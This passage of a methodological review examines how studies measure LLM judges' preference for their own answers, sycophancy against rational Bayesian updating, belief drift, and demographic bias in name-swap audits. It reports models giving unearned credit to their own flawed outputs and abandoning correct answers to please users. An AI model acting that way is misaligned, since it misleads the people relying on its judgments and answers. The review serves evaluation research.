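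A null model that attributes a result to noise therefore doesn't show that the language model is fit for use, but it does help identify the right remedy. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the main agent five times and took the majority decision, the disagreement fell by 39%. Majority voting can, however, make a bias worse. If a model favours one of two equally qualified candidates 60% of the time, the majority of five independent runs will favour that candidate 68% of the time.

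### What a study should report

Other researchers can run a simulated agent through a published test only if the study provides

- every version of every prompt, with the response scale and its labels;
- the norm, and the information and payoffs that the model received;
- the model version, temperature and reasoning settings;
- each individual answer, including refusals and excluded answers, marked by question and run;
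- the code for the metric and the rules for exclusions;
- results for identical repeats or placebo edits;
- the smallest bias that the test could reliably detect.

The individual answers matter most, because averages hide the noise. For example, Zhou and colleagues reported counts of changes in both directions, which made it possible to check their judges against random flipping. The headline rates alone would not have been enough. *BiAxisBias* (2026) is a good example of how to report the rest. It lists the sampling unit, random seed, number of runs and target quantity for each analysis, and comes with the scripts and derived tables.

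## Judges that prefer their own answers

Developers use LLM judges to rank models, choose training data and grade a model's attempts to improve its own work. In each of these jobs, a judge may have to score its own text. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond their merit. To measure it, a researcher has to know both how good the answers were and how accurately the judge could assess their quality.

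### The original finding

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote which, and all three favoured their own. When asked which summary was its own, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries also changed how strongly they preferred them, and self-preference rose with self-recognition. The paper presents this as initial evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it.

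The paper acknowledges that it did not control for the quality of the summaries, but it offers an indirect argument. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 45% chance in the same comparisons. These add up to 115%, but if both judges applied the same standard, the total would be 100% however good either model's summaries were. The real totals were above 100%, so quality alone can't explain the result, but different standards could. A model that values short summaries will write short ones and then prefer them, as it would prefer a short summary by anyone else.

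### When the judge's answer really is better

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers: maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of the maths comparisons. But when only one of the two answers was correct and it chose its own, that choice was right 97% of the time. Models that were better at a task were generally also better at judging it, so much of strong models' self-preference was deserved.

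Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses independent "gold" judges. It subtracts the rate at which these judges prefer a model's answers from the rate at which the model itself prefers them.

A study that skips this kind of correction can get the size of the bias badly wrong. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models to see whether judges favour their own family. The obvious score is a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others. By that score, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so under a permutation null with no family preference, the score would still average +8.4 points for Qwen and −8.0 for Yi. Subtracting those averages leaves both judges favouring their own family by 7.6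 points.

### Hard questions make poor judges

Chen and colleagues also looked at just the comparisons in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. No difference in quality can justify those choices. But the judge had failed to solve these questions itself, and someone who can't solve a problem will often misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them.

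Roytburg and colleagues separate the two kinds of error a judge can make about its own work. Let a be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better than the other model's. Let u be its average probability of voting for its own answer when that answer is worse, and v the same probability when it is better. Then

bias = (1 − a)u − a(1 − v)

The first term is unearned credit, and the second is unrecognised merit. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones and tosses a coin has u = v = 50%. If its own answers are better on 30% of questions, its bias is 0.35 − 0.15, or +20 points. If they are better on 70%, its bias is −20 points, even though it judges in the same way.

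Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on u, but zero is the wrong comparison value for u too, because the coin-tosser scores 50%. They get a better one from the control described earlier, which replaces the judge's own answer with an equally poor answer from another model, the proxy. They call this the *evaluator quality baseline*. The proxy's answer must also be worse than the reference answer, which is the answer that beat the judge's. The judge compares each of these two worse answers with the reference answer, and the researchers subtract the judge's probability of voting for the proxy's answer from its probability of voting for its own.

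If several proxies qualify, the researchers average over them. They then apply a paired t-test, dividing the average difference by its standard error. Both sides of each subtraction use the same judge, question and reference answer, so a question that is merely hard to judge should raise both probabilities equally.

### What survives the control

The researchers applied this baseline to four earlier studies, covering nine datasets and 16 models, mostly from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 2 families.

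| Study reproduced | Datasets | What decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MATH500, MMLU, MBPP+ | Answer keys and code tests |
| *Beyond the Surface* | AlpacaEval (instructions), TruthfulQA, German–English translation | Majority vote of three other models |
| Panickssery and colleagues | XSum, CNN/DailyMail | GPT-5 |
| Mahbub and Feng's study of disguised authorship | QuALITY (reading comprehension) | Answer key |

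The results went both ways. In the following examples, the proxy column comes from subtracting the published difference from the published rate.

| Dataset and judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for a proxy's worse answer | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 points | 1.000 |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 70B | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 points | 0.788 |
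| XSum, GPT-4 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points | 0.98 |
| QuALITY, Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | 6.5 points | < 0.0001 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points | < 0.0001 |
| AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 points | < 0.0001 |

The paper presents each difference as an "updated" rate of self-preference, so some of its rates are negative. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of −6.5% means that it voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for its own.

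The full table has 54 combinations of dataset and judge. In 28 of them (52%), the judge still showed a statistically significant preference for its own answer, whereas chance alone would produce about three such results. In 21 combinations (39%), the difference was zero or negative, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 44%.

The paper's other headline figure is 89.6%, which the introduction gives as the share of measured self-preference due to the judges' uncertainty. The abstract could be taken to mean that the results that stay significant cover 89.6% of all self-preference, but the table fits the introduction's reading better. The figure matches the average relative fall from the original rate to the difference, over the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. (With the summaries included, the average is 93.5%.) In those 50 combinations, the judge was on average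 89.6% as likely to vote for a proxy's worse answer as for its own.

That average gives a combination with 20 questions as much weight as one with 2,341, and its negative differences offset positive ones, so it doesn't mean that only a tenth of each judge's bias is real. For Gemma-2-9B on AlpacaEval, the fall was only 47%.

The control also changes the evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first. In Roytburg and colleagues' controlled version, reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-14B's difference on MBPP+ from 6.9 points to 2.5 but raised it on MATH500 from −2.8 to 18.4.

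### Two wrong answers may not be equally convincing

The proxy test assumes that the judge's worse answer and the proxy's worse answer would be equally tempting if authorship didn't matter. In practice,

measured difference = self-preference + difference in how convincing the two answers are

The news summaries probably violate the assumption. GPT-4's proxies included the newer models Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose summaries could be clearly better than GPT-4's and still worse than the reference summary. GPT-4's −22.8 points is therefore weak evidence that it lacks self-preference.

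For strong judges, the error could be in the opposite direction. On MMLU the difference rose steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 judge, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. Larger models may favour themselves more, or their mistakes may be more plausible than those of the average proxy.

A rational agent can fail the test even if it doesn't care who wrote each answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is B, but the agent gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It answers A and later votes for A over B. If the proxy answered C, the agent votes for B over C. The measured difference is 100 points, although the agent used the same beliefs throughout. If the proxy had also answered A, the difference would be zero.

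Roytburg and colleagues ran this stricter check, using only proxies with the same wrong answer as the judge. They also tried using only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Three large judges had clearly positive differences when the wrong answers matched. The table gives their average differences over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, in points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
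|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |

The same-answer results are the paper's best evidence that some self-preference is real. A mistaken belief about the answer would help the proxy just as much, so the judge must be responding to something else in its own text, such as the reasoning or the style. The other eight judges all scored below zero on this check. With proxies of similar accuracy, only Qwen2.5-72B stays about two standard errors above zero, but this second comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias in the other two.

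### Marking one criterion at a time

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on a different task. Instead of choosing between two answers, the judge decides whether one answer meets a specific criterion, such as "no commas" or passing a particular code test. The metric is

ratio = false passes for the judge's own failures / average false passes for unrelated models' failures

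where both parts are rates, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and 1.9% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and Qwen3 235B's was 0.8, which is not reliably different from 1. On IFEval, which tests simple formatting instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be significant.

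Dividing by the false passes for other models corrects for a judge that is lenient to everyone, but not for failures that are harder to spot, as GPT-5's probably were. When a committee of five models voted on each test, GPT-5's failures still got false passes 4.2 times as often as unrelated models' failures. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so other judges must have missed many of the same errors.

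Pombal and colleagues tried several controls. When they grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, but GPT-oss-120B's fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest. They also checked three properties of the text:

- **Length.** On LiveCodeBench the average ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of outputs and 5.3 for the longest, so length matters but doesn't account for the whole effect.
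- **Perplexity**, a measure of how surprising a text is to the judge. Among the least surprising outputs, the ratio was 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on a medical benchmark called HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval.
- **Self-recognition.** On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 1.9 for outputs that judges identified as their own and 0.7 for those they did not. A judge might also be readier to claim a program that looks correct, so this doesn't show that recognition causes the preference.

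The checks on perplexity and self-recognition covered only the nine open-weight judges, and so left out GPT-5, which had the largest effect.

Another analysis comes close to the proxy test. The researchers compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only criteria that both had failed, so GPT-5 should have failed both outputs on the same criterion. On LiveCodeBench, it wrongly passed its own outputs 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, and on HealthBench 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. This control has the same weakness as Roytburg and colleagues' main test, because one program's error can be harder to spot than another's even when both fail the same test. It also covers only one judge. But the errors would have to differ greatly in subtlety for that alone to produce the LiveCodeBench result.

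### One answer, eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compare how different models rank the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight unlabelled answers from 1 (best) to 8. The main metric is the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. A positive number means the model ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did. The two rank columns below follow from the study's published averages.

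| Model | Rank from the other judges | Rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

Answer quality alone doesn't explain why some judges prefer their own answers more than others do. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 about equally, but Sol's preference for its own answers was more than four times as large as Sonnet's.

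Being near the top or bottom of the ranking still affects a model's score. Claude Opus 5 could not have scored much above +1.0, because the other judges put it second on average. For a model near the bottom, random error looks like self-preference. If Qwen 3.8 27B ranked the answers at random one time in eight and otherwise agreed with the other judges, it would score about +0.32 without favouring itself. Random error can't explain the results for Opus or the two GPT models, because it would move their rankings of their own answers toward 4.5, the middle of the list.

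This design and the proxy test leave different gaps. The proxy test compares two different answers using the same judge, while Ansari and colleagues compare how different judges, whose standards may differ, rank the same answer. If Sol gives more weight to verifiable claims than the other judges do, it will write answers full of them and rank those answers highly. It might even be right to, because the doctors' blind review of the answers is incomplete. A proxy test would show whether Sol ranks another model's answer of the same kind just as highly.

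Recognising the author's name is not the main cause of the preference. When the researchers labelled each answer to 200 of the questions with its author, the average difference fell only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Panickssery and colleagues had found that swapping the labels on XSum summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so names may have had more effect on older models.

Familiar text is a more likely cause. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave each word or word piece in their own family's answers about twice the probability, on average, that they gave those in other families' answers. Adding this measure to a statistical model that already included quality and length reduced the same-family effect by 61%. This result is correlational, and a smaller family effect remained. A judge that rewards familiar text gives its own model family an unearned advantage,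 even though it isn't favouring itself as an author. Hiding which model wrote each answer would do little to reduce that advantage. The choice of judges matters more. Changing the make-up of a panel balanced across the four families changed the outcome of 18.5% of the comparisons.

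## Giving way to the user: sycophancy and rational updating

Language models often abandon a correct answer as soon as a user objects, even though a model that overrates its own answers should be hard to talk out of them. Researchers usually count such reversals as sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the user says or wants by more than the evidence warrants. But a user's disagreement is evidence, so a rational agent would sometimes change its answer too.

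### When a model should change its answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model gives its own answer a probability p of being right, and an independent user, who is right with probability r, names the other one. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its original answer should become

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

Suppose a user who is right 80% of the time disagrees with a model's answer. If the model was 70% confident, its confidence should fall to about 37% and it should switch. If it was 95% confident, its confidence should fall to about 83% and it should keep its answer. A rational agent switches when its confidence in its answer is lower than the user's reliability. This also holds with more than two options if the agent considers the other answers equally likely and a mistaken user is equally likely to give any of the wrong ones.

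Suppose an agent with no wish to please anyone is 70% sure of 500 answers and 95% sure of another 500. It is well calibrated, so 350 of the first group and 475 of the second are right. A researcher has a simulated user contradict each of these 825 right answers. If the agent thinks users are right 80% of the time, it gives up the 350 answers it was less sure of, for a "sycophancy rate" of 42%. The rate is 0% if it thinks users are right 60% of the time, and 100% if it thinks they are right 97% of the time.

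Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this kind of rate in four small open models. The simulated user said he thought a particular wrong answer was right and asked whether the model was sure. On average across four question sets, the models gave up between 17% (Qwen3-8B) and 74% (Llama 3.2 3B) of their right answers. On EX-FEVER, a fact-checking set, Llama 3.2 3B was right 60% of the time and gave up 97% of its right answers. An agent that was 60% sure of every answer and thought users were right 70% of the time would have given up all of them, so a rate this high need not mean that the model simply submits to users. Random flips also raise the rate, because it counts only changes from right to wrong.

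The formula assumes that the user formed his opinion independently. If he is repeating what the same model told him yesterday, his opinion adds no evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user making the same mistake about a chatbot. The chatbot gives him examples chosen to fit his hypothesis, and he treats them as independent evidence. Even if he reasons perfectly from there, he grows more confident without learning anything about the world.

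### An ideal observer for advice

To compare a model with the formula, a researcher needs the model's confidence and the adviser's reliability. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had both in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and took each model's confidence from its token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy. A second prompt reported the answer of another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and chose its answers. The second prompt either showed the model its own first answer or hid it.

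The table shows how much more or less confident Gemma 3 12B, the main model, was in its first answer than an ideal Bayesian observer would have been.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | +21 points |
| Agrees | +5 points | +9 points |
| Disagrees | −30 points | +9 points |

When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models are especially sensitive to contradiction, and that this differs from sycophancy because a sycophantic model would also overweight agreement.

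Much of that asymmetry could come from the probability scale. Suppose an agent gives all advice twice the weight it should. If the agent is 90% sure and the adviser is 80% accurate, the agent's confidence moves 2.6 times too far after disagreement but only 1.3 times too far after agreement, because it can't exceed 100%. In this condition, Gemma also couldn't see that the advice contradicted its first answer. A general tendency to overweight advice fits the results about as well as a special sensitivity to criticism.

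The results for weak advisers show that Gemma does overweight advice. A rational agent should ignore an adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-option question, because its advice is no better than a coin flip. Yet Gemma switched more often than not unless it was at least 77% sure of its answer. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%, when they should have been 60% and 70%.

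According to the prompt, the adviser had learned from the same data, which suggests that the two models would make some of the same mistakes. That makes Gemma's switches harder to defend. If the model is right on 70% of questions and the adviser on 50%, and both are wrong on 25%, then the adviser alone is wrong on another 25% and the model alone on 5%. The model is therefore right in five out of six disagreements.

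The right-hand column of the table is closer to an ordinary conversation, in which a model can see what it said before. There Gemma was slightly too stubborn after opposing advice, and switched 39% of the time instead of 85%. When it received no advice, seeing its own answer raised its confidence by 21 points. The answer contained no new information, so a rational agent's confidence would not have changed. Gemma was not just copying, because it corrected a planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time in a simple test. When the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model, the effect disappeared. A rational agent would do the reverse, because only another model's answer would give it new evidence.

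### The user compared with other sources

*BASIL* separates deference to the user from deference to opinions in general. It asks models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is morally acceptable, in three versions of the prompt. The first contains no opinion, the second gives a named third party's belief that the outcome will occur, and the third gives the same belief as the user's own, using the words "I believe". The table gives the average shifts in log-odds.

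| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A shift of 1.16 moves a probability from 50% to 76%, while a shift of 0.07 moves it only to 52%. Most of GPT-4o mini's apparent sycophancy was a response it gave to anyone's opinion. The figure for the smallest model depends on the method, and fell to 0.35 when the researchers sampled five answers per question. The control also isn't perfectly matched, because a user might know more about the case than a stranger with a random first name, which would justify some further shift.

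*BASIL* also measures whether the user's opinion moves a model closer to the Bayesian answer implied by its own stated beliefs. The opinion increased GPT-4o mini's error by about 10 percentage points when its estimate was too high and reduced it by about the same amount when its estimate was too low. The paper describes the improvement as being right for the wrong reason, because social pressure happens to offset a model's tendency to update too little.

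Most of this pattern follows from how the paper sorts the cases. When an estimate rises, the error grows if the estimate was already too high and shrinks if it was too low, unless it overshoots. The Bayesian answer also leaves out the user's opinion, so a fair response to that opinion counts as an error. If the answer without the opinion is 60% and the user is right 60% of the time, the correct answer with it is 69%, but an agent that gives 69% is marked as 9 points off. The measure would be fairer if the model were also asked how likely the user would be to hold that opinion if it were right and if it were wrong.

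Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference to users is part of a general tendency to revise answers in response to anything in the prompt. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly, adding a sentence that endorsed a plausible wrong answer and varying its stated source. Experts and textbooks changed the models' answers far more often than users did. Users had somewhat more influence than a neutral third party, as in *BASIL*. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that switched usually sided with the source.

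A rational agent would rank the sources in this order. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt listed a higher past accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). But the study doesn't compare the size of these effects with what Bayes' rule would require, so it doesn't show how much of the deference is excessive.

In a further experiment, some prompts said that the user would see the answer, and others said that only a private grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect in both cases, although the models passed checks of whether they understood the difference. If the models agreed in order to win approval, they should have agreed more when the user would see the answer. However, both versions also said that only correctness would count, which may have removed the reason to please the user.

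Models that deferred more to users also deferred more to credible sources. In a test set split equally between questions the model had initially answered correctly and incorrectly, the suggested answer was wrong when the model had been right and right when it had been wrong. A model would therefore score 50% by following either every suggestion or none. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Sonnet therefore distinguished more between the two sources, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus.

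Giving way to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources also seem to depend on some of the same weights. In two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues used examples of sycophancy to select 1,000 weights, out of billions, and set them to zero. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights using examples with reliable sources instead, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples reproduced 70% to 85% of the original set.

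### Changes of mind that a rational agent could not predict

The martingale test does not require anyone to know how far a belief should move. It uses the fact that a rational agent's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. In the opening example, a model that is 70% sure expects the user to disagree 38% of the time, which would lower its confidence to 36.8%. It expects him to agree 62% of the time, which would raise its confidence to 90.3%. The average is

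0.38 × 36.8% + 0.62 × 90.3% = 70%

If the model's own information implies that its confidence will fall on average, its confidence should already be lower. A researcher can therefore test for predictable drift without knowing the right answers. An agent that counted the user's opinion twice would fail this test because its confidence would end up at 65% on average.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a regression across many questions:

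change in belief = M × initial belief + constant + error

M should be zero. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the researchers call entrenchment. If M is negative, beliefs tend to move back toward the middle, as they would if an agent overreacted to new evidence. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and decisions about conference papers. An LLM judge read a probability from each step of the model's reasoning. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. M averaged 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for the Reddit opinions.

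In some runs, He and colleagues told the models to hold on to their initial beliefs, which should have raised M considerably. M averaged 0.082 with this instruction and 0.075 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. All three negative scores came from runs with the instruction. Either the models didn't follow the instruction or M is not very sensitive to entrenchment.

A positive M can also have other causes. If a model states the same belief more firmly at each step, so that its distance from 50% grows by a tenth each time, M will be 0.1. The beliefs of a rational but underconfident agent would also drift away from 50%. Suppose events it gives a 60% chance happen 80% of the time, and it then sees evidence that is right 80% of the time. Its belief will rise to 67% on average, although it applies Bayes' rule correctly. The fault is in its prior, but the test can't distinguish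 a bad prior from bad updating.

Errors in reading the beliefs push M in the opposite direction. If true beliefs vary across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points and the judge's independent errors have one of 10 points, a perfectly rational agent will score

M = −10² / (20² + 10²) = −0.2

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* corrects for this false overreaction. After the correction, the five models in that study still overreacted to new experimental results, whether or not the prompt included the chemical details. Their beliefs moved most after the first batch of data. This overreaction need not conflict with the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because they mostly studied models reasoning alone, with no new data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids errors of this kind by computing the model's beliefs directly from its token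 probabilities.

Some faults leave M at zero. A model that never updates its beliefs scores zero, and so does one that moves 5 points toward "yes" on every question, because the constant in the regression absorbs the shift. The test also doesn't work with a simulated user who always disagrees. A rational agent that expects users to agree 62% of the time will lose confidence in every such conversation, and the researcher could predict the drop even though the agent couldn't.

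### Do models learn more from good news?

An older claim about biased updating concerns rewards and resembles the dispute over human optimism. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 choose repeatedly between two slot machines. They fitted a model to its choices in which the estimated value of a machine moves a fraction of the way toward each new result. This fraction, the learning rate, was 0.87 when the result was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. The asymmetry reversed for the machine Claude had not chosen, and disappeared when the prompt said someone else had played.

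Schubert and colleagues compared these rates with those of small networks they had trained to play such games almost optimally. These networks showed the same pattern in all three situations, so the researchers call the asymmetry rational for these tasks.

Players who appear to learn more from wins than from losses may be updating their beliefs equally on both. A Bayesian who starts with every winning probability equally likely has a learning rate of 1/3 for the first result from a machine and 1/12 for the tenth, whether the result is good or bad. If near-optimal players still appear to learn more from wins, the fitted model is probably misrepresenting how they choose. For example, a player with good reason to prefer one machine will keep playing it after a loss, and a model with fixed learning rates can fit this behavior only with a very low rate for losses. Fitting the same model to a simulated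 learner with equal rates for good and bad results would test whether the method can produce the gap by itself. Until someone runs that check on newer language models, different fitted rates are poor evidence that a language model favors good news.

### Pressure that carries no information

If an objection contains no information, a rational agent should not change its beliefs, and zero is the right comparison value. But most objections contain some. Suppose users ask "Are you sure?" after 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The question is then four times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one, which makes it as strong evidence of an error as disagreement from a user who is right 80% of the time. The simulated user in the study by Ma, Zou and colleagues also named an alternative answer, which gives a rational agent more reason to reconsider.

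The adviser with 50% accuracy is a better example of empty pressure, because the model is told that the advice is worthless. The confidence Gemma gained from seeing its own answer is another. Neither example requires guessing how much the model should trust its source.

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tried to test models with user opinions that carry no information about whether a claim is true. They wrote prompts about 349 claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious, in which the user sounds anywhere from sceptical to convinced. They excluded any prompt that offered new evidence. LLM judges estimated the probability of the claim implied by the user's wording and the probability implied by the model's reply. The score is 100 times the slope of the model's log-odds on the user's, so a score of 20 means that the model's log-odds move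 a fifth as far as the user's.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

If a user's belief in a claim rises from 20% to 80%, and GLM-5.2 would otherwise be neutral on it, the belief expressed in the model's reply rises from about 40% to 60%. Under Bayes' rule, the correct score depends on what the user knows. If the user had independent evidence and stated a well-calibrated probability, a neutral agent should adopt the user's log-odds in full and score 100. A score of zero, meaning the user's belief has no effect on the reply, is correct only if the user knows nothing relevant that the model doesn't. That is a reasonable assumption for widely studied public questions, so the higher scores are good evidence of sycophancy.

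The exact values are less certain, because all the models scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash, although the ranking hardly changed. The instruction scores come from requests such as one for a report that assumes a doubtful claim. A model might write the report without believing the claim, so these scores reflect its candour more than its updating. Botas and colleagues kept only requests where accuracy clearly mattered to the user or to others, which makes it hard to excuse a model for not flagging a doubtful claim. They also point out that a model with rigid beliefs would score well.

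### Who decides how reliable the user is?

In most tests the researcher decides how often the user is right, and doesn't tell the model. If the simulated user contradicts only right answers, he is wrong every time, and the best policy is to ignore him. A model trained on such examples may learn to ignore real corrections as well. When Ma, Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on EX-FEVER, the share of right answers it gave up fell by 33 percentage points. But the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown supporting evidence also fell, by 49 to 54 points. Each of the three models that had learned to resist pressure showed some loss of this kind on three of the four question sets.

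Researchers could instead state the user's accuracy in the prompt, or estimate from real conversations how often users who object turn out to be right. That rate will vary by subject, since people know more about their own symptoms than about the latitude of a distant city. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight the user's view should get, because it also depends on the model's role and the stakes. They insist, however, that researchers judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right.

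When the user's reliability is unknown, a study can report how reliable the user would have to be for the model's behaviour to be rational. By this measure, Gemma treated a 50% accurate adviser as if it were 77% accurate, and a 70% accurate one as if it were 96% accurate. The calculation requires the model's confidence before the objection, which most studies of flip rates don't record. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message.

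## Race and gender in decision audits

In an audit for race or gender bias, researchers change who the prompt is about, whereas in a sycophancy test they change what the user says. They usually swap a name or pronoun, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and attribute any change in the answer to the person's race or gender. Economists used this method on employers long before language models existed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a 2004 experiment in which fictitious résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

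With a language model the method needs an extra control, because rewording a sentence can also change the answer.

### A placebo for the name swap

Yang and colleagues pair each demographic edit with a placebo edit of about the same size. In one patient description, for example, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, so the placebo also changed one, turning a "somewhat" intense ache into a "fairly" intense one.

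The flip rates given earlier for the MedQA questions, 14.9% for gender swaps and 14.1% for paraphrases, came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In a 70-billion-parameter version, gender swaps changed 7.4% of answers and paraphrases changed 6.0% (p = 0.04). The researchers had removed questions where gender was medically relevant, so an unbiased agent should have changed its answers equally often after either edit. The larger model's excess of 1.4 points, or about 13 of the 919 cases, is only modest evidence of gender bias, because the p-value isn't corrected for testing two models.

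Yang and colleagues also reanalysed MedPerturb, the study of medical advice mentioned earlier, which had reported that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced doctors. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three triage questions, five metrics and two Llama models. After correction for multiple testing, only five tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations, to the smaller model's prompts, and none involved gender.

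Their third reanalysis is harder to interpret. Q-Pain is a set of invented cases in which a model decides whether to treat a patient's pain. The original study found that GPT-2 treated some racial groups worse. Yang and colleagues compared eight groups of patients in pairs and found significant differences in 5 of 28 pairs. In three of those five, the model refused treatment to Asian men more often. For four of the five, paraphrasing the case by an equal amount also changed the refusal rate significantly. But both edits can have significant effects even when one effect is much larger. Subtracting the paraphrase effect directly showed no disadvantage for Asian men compared with White men, but none of the five significant pairs compared those two groups. The reanalysis therefore weakens the original claim but doesn't refute it.

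### Flip rates lose size and direction

A flip rate counts only changed answers. A measure of divergence compares the probabilities themselves, case by case. Yang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

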